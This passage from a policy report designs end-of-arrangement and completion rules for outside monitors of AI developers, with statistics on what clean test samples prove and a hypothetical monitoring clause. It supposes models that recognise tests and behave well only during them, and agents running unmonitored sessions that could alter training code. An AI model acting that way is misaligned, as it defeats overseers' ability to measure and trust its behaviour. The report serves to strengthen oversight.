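A confidentiality clause that stops a monitor from giving its reasons mostly hurts developers with nothing to hide. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell these 90 developers from the 60 that do have something to hide, so they see a 40% chance that any one of the 90 is hiding something.

By the same numbers, a monitor's continued presence roughly halves the probability that a developer is concealing something, from 10% to just under 5% (40 of the 850 developers whose monitors stay). But this holds only because these monitors usually leave when something is badly wrong. If they left concealing developers at the same rate as others, the figure would stay at 10%, and the public could learn nothing about concealment from a company's boast that it hosts independent evaluators.

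### From notice to handover

The side that wants to end the arrangement should first give the other written notice, copied to the developer's board, naming the clause and the facts it relies on. From that day, the developer must preserve every record relevant to the dispute. The same procedure should apply whichever side starts it, so that a developer can't avoid explaining itself by ending the arrangement itself.

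The other side then gets time to fix the problem. Ten working days would be reasonable for a missing dataset, and two for a danger that is still developing. The developer should be able to offer a substitute that lets the monitor answer the same question. For example, if a set of logs contains customer data, the developer could remove the customers' names and supply the rest.

If this fails, the monitor suspends its work and says so publicly. It issues no new conclusions, but it keeps its contract and can restart quickly. The UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which inspects places of detention in countries that have joined a treaty, has used suspension with mixed results. It suspended a visit to Ukraine in May 2016 after the security service denied it access to some sites, and completed the visit that September after the government relented. It suspended a visit to Australia in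 October 2022 when two states refused it entry to some facilities, and cancelled the visit four months later because it still lacked the assurances it wanted. A suspension of an AI assessment should last no more than perhaps thirty days, since the developer's models will keep changing while the monitor is not assessing them.

When an arrangement does end early, both sides should publish a statement within four business days, the American deadline for auditors. It can be short:

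> The monitor ended its assessment of agent monitoring on 3 March. The company had refused to supply the February access logs, which it had promised in section 4 of the mandate, and did not reverse its refusal within ten working days. The monitor has no opinion on how much agent activity the company monitored in February. It has sent two unresolved findings to the board and will publish them by 1 April. The company says the logs contain customer data and that it offered a summary. The monitor considers the summary inadequate.

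It reveals no trade secrets. A reader might well side with the company, which is a good sign that the format is fair.

The last step is to hand over the evidence safely. The usual security rules can make this difficult, because a monitor that may work only on the company's devices loses its notes when it loses access. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluators' notes under agreed rules, and warn that too much control by the developer over notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence. However, a copy in escrow could also be stolen. A safer version might leave the encrypted files on the company's premises and give the escrow agent the key and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The company could still destroy the files, but the loss would be noticed.

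The monitor should handle notes of private conversations separately, because the company should never learn who said what. Before leaving, the monitor should also give the company's engineers full details of any unfixed security weakness, however bad the dispute between them, because withholding those details as leverage would be indefensible.

A replacement monitor should be free to ask the old one why it left. American auditing standards require a new auditor to ask its predecessor about this before accepting the job, with the client's permission, and to consider what it implies if the client refuses. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI auditors so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Those terms should include a rule on talking to the previous auditor.

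### Will developers refuse?

One objection is that no developer would agree to these exit terms. Participation is voluntary, evaluators need access more than companies need evaluators, and METR thought it necessary to offer a silent exit as recently as this spring. A company's lawyers will expect a public statement about a broken-off safety review to help anyone suing the company. If strict exit terms drive developers away, developers may face less scrutiny than they do now.

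The record since September is more encouraging. Anthropic first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, then gave up its veto over METR's findings and accepted that METR could question redactions in public. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had become more open as they went on. OpenAI has accepted that Transluce will publish which of its requests were refused, and that Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo. These concessions cover what evaluators can report, not how their work ends, so they don't prove that either company would accept the full sequence. But a developer that already lets an evaluator list refused requests gives up little more by letting the evaluator say that a refusal ended the work.

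Developers could also benefit. The probability example suggests that an honest company should want its monitor to be able to explain a harmless departure, and the time to cure protects the company from a monitor that quits in anger. If a few developers accepted such terms, the public could reasonably ask the others why they had not. That pressure would be weak if every developer refused.

A developer that won't accept the whole sequence could start with the least demanding part, a promise that the public will learn when an assessment ended and who ended it. It would be hard to call those two facts trade secrets. If a developer refused even that, the monitor could publish the exit terms before it started work, so that readers knew from the first report that the company could end the arrangement without telling the public.

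Voluntary terms probably won't get more than that from a reluctant company. Legislators and regulators set the exit rules for auditors, rather than letting each company decide whether to disclose a dismissal. Illinois law requires large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028. The state could also require them to report a change of auditor and attach the auditor's own account, without changing anything else in the Act.

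## How can a mandate define when monitoring is no longer needed?

A monitoring arrangement needs rules for when its work is finished, even if it never breaks down. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) describes METR's access at Anthropic without mentioning an end date or a completion test, and Amodei has called that access permanent. A monitor with permanent access can still finish individual tasks. For example, it could establish that agent monitoring covers a training cluster, then move its staff to a question nobody has examined yet. A completion condition therefore works best when it applies to one task and leaves the rest of the mandate in force.

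### Four ways to end a task

The simplest rule is a fixed end date. Charnock and colleagues note that it lets both sides plan their staff time and security, which may make developers more willing to take part. But unless both sides agree to an extension, the work stops on that date even if questions remain open. A developer can therefore gain by delaying. Suppose a monitor has a three-month term of about 60 working days, and the developer takes ten working days to answer each request. If each question depends on the previous answer, the monitor can get answers to only six. The developer can also postpone a risky change, such as giving its agents a new tool, until the week after the monitor leaves.

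A sunset is a milder kind of fixed date, because the mandate lapses only if nobody renews it. Someone then has to look at the evidence and decide whether to renew. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose an unusual version for an independent body that would judge AI companies' public answers about who can stop a dangerous decision. If no laboratory or investment fund has taken part after two years, the body would dissolve and say so publicly.

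This rule would close a failed institution that would otherwise exist only as a name for companies to cite. However, companies could also force the body to close by ignoring it for two years, and one half-hearted participant would be enough to keep it open. A monitoring programme that copied the rule should require more, such as two leading developers that have granted the access it asks for.

A mandate can end monitoring when the work is done rather than on a fixed date. In what Charnock and colleagues call a flexible-duration assessment, the monitor leaves once it has completed the specified tests, or has enough evidence on each question to reach an agreed level of confidence. The mandate can also set a maximum length to keep the review from running too long.

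A developer can prepare for a list. If the mandate names 40 attacks that agent monitoring must catch, engineers will make sure it catches those 40, but it may still miss others. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game completion criteria "from the day they matter", for instance by defining them so narrowly that they exclude the real uncertainty. They propose that an outside body define a complete review before it starts, much as medical researchers register what counts as success before a trial. The monitor could also keep part of the list secret until the test.

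A mandate could end monitoring after a period of sustained compliance, which is the usual test in police consent decrees. As with those decrees, a paid monitor that also judges compliance has a reason to prolong its work. If any failure restarts a two-year compliance period, an engineer at the developer who discovers one in month 23 has a strong reason to keep quiet. The rule should therefore treat failures the developer reports more leniently than those it hides.

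The fourth way to end a monitor's task is to hand it to a body with stronger powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to American banking before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement. Unlike a private monitor, a regulator can compel a developer that would otherwise withdraw from its contract.

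A body that replaces an existing monitor may have more power but know less. A developer could cite the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 as a reason to dismiss its embedded evaluators, even if the auditor never tests agent monitoring. A better rule would keep the old monitor in place until the new one has answered the same question once, with access at least as good. Having both do the work for one cycle would be expensive, but it would show whether they reach the same answer.

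### Continuous presence and the case for stopping rules

Charnock and colleagues would prefer monitors to stay permanently. When a monitor leaves, no outsider examines the developer's changes until the next review. A monitor that stays can examine changes as they happen. It can also follow a repair to completion and check later that it still works, without renegotiating access and relearning the systems each time. They think the pace of AI progress probably already justifies continuous assessment, with flexible-duration reviews as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators. They concede that the cost would be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews work about as well, but they expect few such cases.

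The shortage of evaluators is probably a stronger objection than the cost. Between March and November 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and six of its staff now have employee-level access there. Embedding six people at each of five developers would require 30 evaluators, plus outside colleagues to review their findings. An evaluator who spends a fourth quarter confirming that Anthropic's alerts still reach the right staff can't spend it at Google or Meta, neither of which has announced an embedded team.

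The risk of capture is another reason for stopping rules, because a monitor that never leaves has more time to adopt its host's point of view. Charnock and colleagues warn that, without clear stopping rules, a flexible-duration review may continue after further work has little value. This concern applies at least as much to continuous reviews.

Separate rules for the monitor's presence and for its tasks would resolve much of this disagreement. The pace of change at a leading developer justifies keeping a small team inside, but each of the team's tasks can still end or shrink. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year and reviewing training runs and releases when they happen. They would use software to track whatever changes fastest and raise an alert when a system departs from its certified settings.

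### How changes void earlier evidence

Evidence about AI systems can go out of date quickly. METR's updated review of Anthropic's February risk report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted in the review that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

A developer can also invalidate evidence without changing the model, by giving agents new permissions or tools. Suppose an external monitor finds that agent monitoring covers 99% of sessions on a cluster where agents can only read the training code, and the developer then lets them edit it. Coverage may still be 99%, but an unmonitored agent could now alter the next model, so the remaining gap may no longer be acceptable. A new tool can make the 99% figure wrong. For example, if it lets agents start other agents, the monitoring software may not recognise the new sessions.

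A reset trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that sends the monitor back to an earlier stage of its work. Charnock and colleagues list events that should prompt a new review, and most of them would also serve as reset triggers:

- a major increase in the model's capabilities
- more computing power for the model while it works, or access to more tools
- a change to agent monitoring or to agents' permissions
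- a serious incident, or evidence that a safety control has failed.

Brundage and colleagues note that an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger re-certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting.

If each new model restarts a six-month countdown to the end of monitoring, and a developer gives its staff a new model every two months, monitoring will never end. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic instead applied its conclusion to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's review. This avoids constant resets, but a developer that decides for itself whether a new model is within scope has an incentive to decide that it is.

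A mandate can avoid both problems by matching the reset to the event that triggers it. A new model might require only a fresh sample, while a hidden incident could restart the whole task. Step-down stages also make resets less drastic, and they mean that nobody has to certify the developer as permanently safe. The monitor moves from full to reduced checks as the evidence improves, and moves back if something changes. The IAEA reduces its checks in this way once it has drawn its broader conclusion about a country.

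### What a clean record proves

Before a monitor steps down, someone has to decide how many clean tests are enough. Suppose a safeguard fails in a share *p* of sessions, and the monitor tests *n* sessions independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

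The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Sixty clean tests therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 5%. By the same formula, showing 99% coverage takes a sample of about 300, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests.

A 1% limit can still allow many failures. If agents run 200,000 sessions a month on the cluster, 1% is 2,000 unmonitored sessions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the related point that a clean record puts a limit on the risk of a long campaign of agent work only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause.

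#### When the formula fails

The formula assumes independent tests, but 300 runs of one task are not independent, since a model that handles the task safely once will probably do so again. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that developers have published. OpenAI ran one task repeatedly, whereas Anthropic counted challenge tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A developer that reports 0% without giving the number of tests may have rounded down a low failure rate.

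The formula also holds only if the system stays the same. If the monitor ran 200 of its 300 tests on last quarter's model, only 100 apply to the current one, and the limit for that model is about 3%. The monitor must also recognise every failure it sees. If it recognises only half, the limit from 300 clean tests doubles to about 2%.

The most serious problem is a model that can tell tests from real work. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, 300 clean tests count as only 30, and the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour rises to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. The monitor can avoid much of this problem by sampling completed sessions from agents' ordinary work, though such samples are better for checking coverage than for learning what a model would do in a rare situation.

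Repeated checks increase the chance that a review ends wrongly. Suppose agent monitoring misses 5% of sessions. A sample of 60 will still be clean, with no missed sessions, about 5% of the time. If the mandate ends the review at the first clean sample, and the monitor draws a new sample every quarter, the review has about a 17% chance of ending wrongly within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Requiring two clean samples in a row removes most of this error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general solution, a limit that testers can recalculate after every test and that remains valid whenever they decide to stop.

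#### Unknown and very rare failures

A mandate could also use Li and colleagues' method to decide when an open-ended search is complete. The method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The classic estimate of this chance, called the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If ten kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 500 sessions, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%. The mandate could let the search end when the upper limit falls below, say, 1%.

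The new method gave tighter limits than two methods based on the Good–Turing estimate when applied to records of real coding agents. Its basic version assumes that testers draw tasks independently from the mix the system will face in use, though Li and colleagues also extend it to tests with a different mix. Under these assumptions, the chance of a new kind of failure cannot rise as testing continues. But a new model can introduce new kinds of failure, so the monitor would have to start counting again.

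For very rare harms, no practical number of clean tests is enough. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe either in one session in 100,000 or half as often. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 clean tests would shift the odds between the two rates by a factor of only about 1.6. Kaur argues that in such cases evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

A skilled red team can sometimes supply that evidence with far fewer tests. If a team defeats weak agent monitoring nine times in ten and strong monitoring one time in ten, a single failed attack shifts the odds ninefold in favour of strong monitoring. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary test for a one-in-a-thousand harm would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this. The monitor would have to know the team's success rates, which it could estimate by having the team attack copies of the system with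 known weaknesses.

A completion condition based on sampling suits questions such as how much agent traffic a company monitors, but not whether a model would sabotage its developer given a good opportunity. For the sabotage question, a fixed end date with a public decision on renewal would be more honest, because nobody would have to claim that the monitor had settled it.

### A model completion clause

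The clause below is a hypothetical example written for this report. It covers one task, checking the monitoring of agents on a training cluster.

> Each quarter, the monitor draws 475 sessions at random from the cluster's access log. The developer passes if agent monitoring missed at most one of them, staff reviewed every high-severity alert within 24 hours, and the developer has fixed every weakness the monitor reported more than 30 days earlier. The task starts at "full", with red-teaming, staff interviews and the quarterly test. After two passes in a row it moves to "reduced", with the quarterly test alone, and after two more in a row it closes. The independent reviewer named in Schedule A decides on each move within ten working days and publishes the reasons. The developer notifies the monitor before it gives agents on the cluster a new model, or a tool or permission that lets them alter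 training code, model weights or monitoring software. The monitor then tests 475 sessions run after the change, and the task cannot move down until the developer passes. A failed test, or a serious incident that agent monitoring missed, sets the count of passes to zero. The task also returns to full if a sample contains five or more missed sessions, or if the developer fails to notify the monitor of a change, or of an incident within two working days of discovering it. For two years after the task closes, the monitor can still read the records of model and permission changes. It may resume full checks within five working days of any such change, failed test, missed serious incident or failure to notify, and once a year without giving a reason.

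The clause allows one missed session because a rule allowing none would often fail good developers. If a developer's monitoring misses one session in 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain no misses only 74% of the time, and two samples in a row 55%. Finding at most one miss in a sample of 475 supports 99% coverage with the same 95% confidence as finding none in 300. The developer missing one in 1,000 would pass this coverage test about 92% of the time, or 84% for two quarters in a row. A developer that missed 1% of sessions would pass twice in a row only about once in 400 tries.

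The reviewer decides whether to end the task because the developer may want it to end too early and the monitor may want it to continue. The developer can check each session that the monitor reports as missed, so the monitor can't prolong the task by citing vague doubts. Paragraph 6 lets the monitor read the change records so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer to report changes.

#### One invented developer over four quarters

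Suppose a developer called Northgate accepts this clause in January. It reviews every alert on time and fixes every reported weakness within 30 days, so the table shows only coverage.

| Quarter | Events | Missed sessions out of 475 | Passes in a row | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red team finds a way to delay alerts, and Northgate fixes it in 12 days | 0 | 1 | Full |
| 2 | No major changes | 1 | 2 | Reduced |
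| 3 | Northgate introduces a new model in August, after notifying the monitor | 9 | 0 | Full |
| 4 | Northgate has repaired its monitoring, and the monitor tests it again | 0 | 1 | Full |

In the third quarter, the new model often hands work to subagents, and the monitoring software misses some of their sessions. The monitor finds nine missed sessions, 1.9% of its sample, and the task returns to full monitoring. Northgate fixes the fault in September. By the end of December the task has one pass, as it did in March. If the task passes every later test, it can move to reduced monitoring in the spring and close in the autumn.

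A six-month fixed term, a list of tests to pass, or a requirement of two quarters of sustained compliance would each have ended the task in June. Nobody outside the company would then have been checking coverage when the new model arrived. A yearly audit by a regulator might have found the fault, but perhaps not until the following year. The example's dates favour the clause, because a monitor working under the simpler rules might also have caught the fault if Northgate had introduced the model in May.

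Another weakness of the clause is the wait for the monitor to complete its sample. If that takes two weeks and agents on the cluster run 20,000 sessions a week, agent monitoring will have missed roughly 760 sessions by then. Northgate could reduce this number by giving the new model to a small group of staff first and waiting for the result before the rest of the staff use it. That would delay its research by about two weeks for each major model, and a developer in a close race might refuse. A compromise would be to require the trial group only when the change lets agents alter training code, model weights or monitoring software, because a missed session could do the most harm in those cases.
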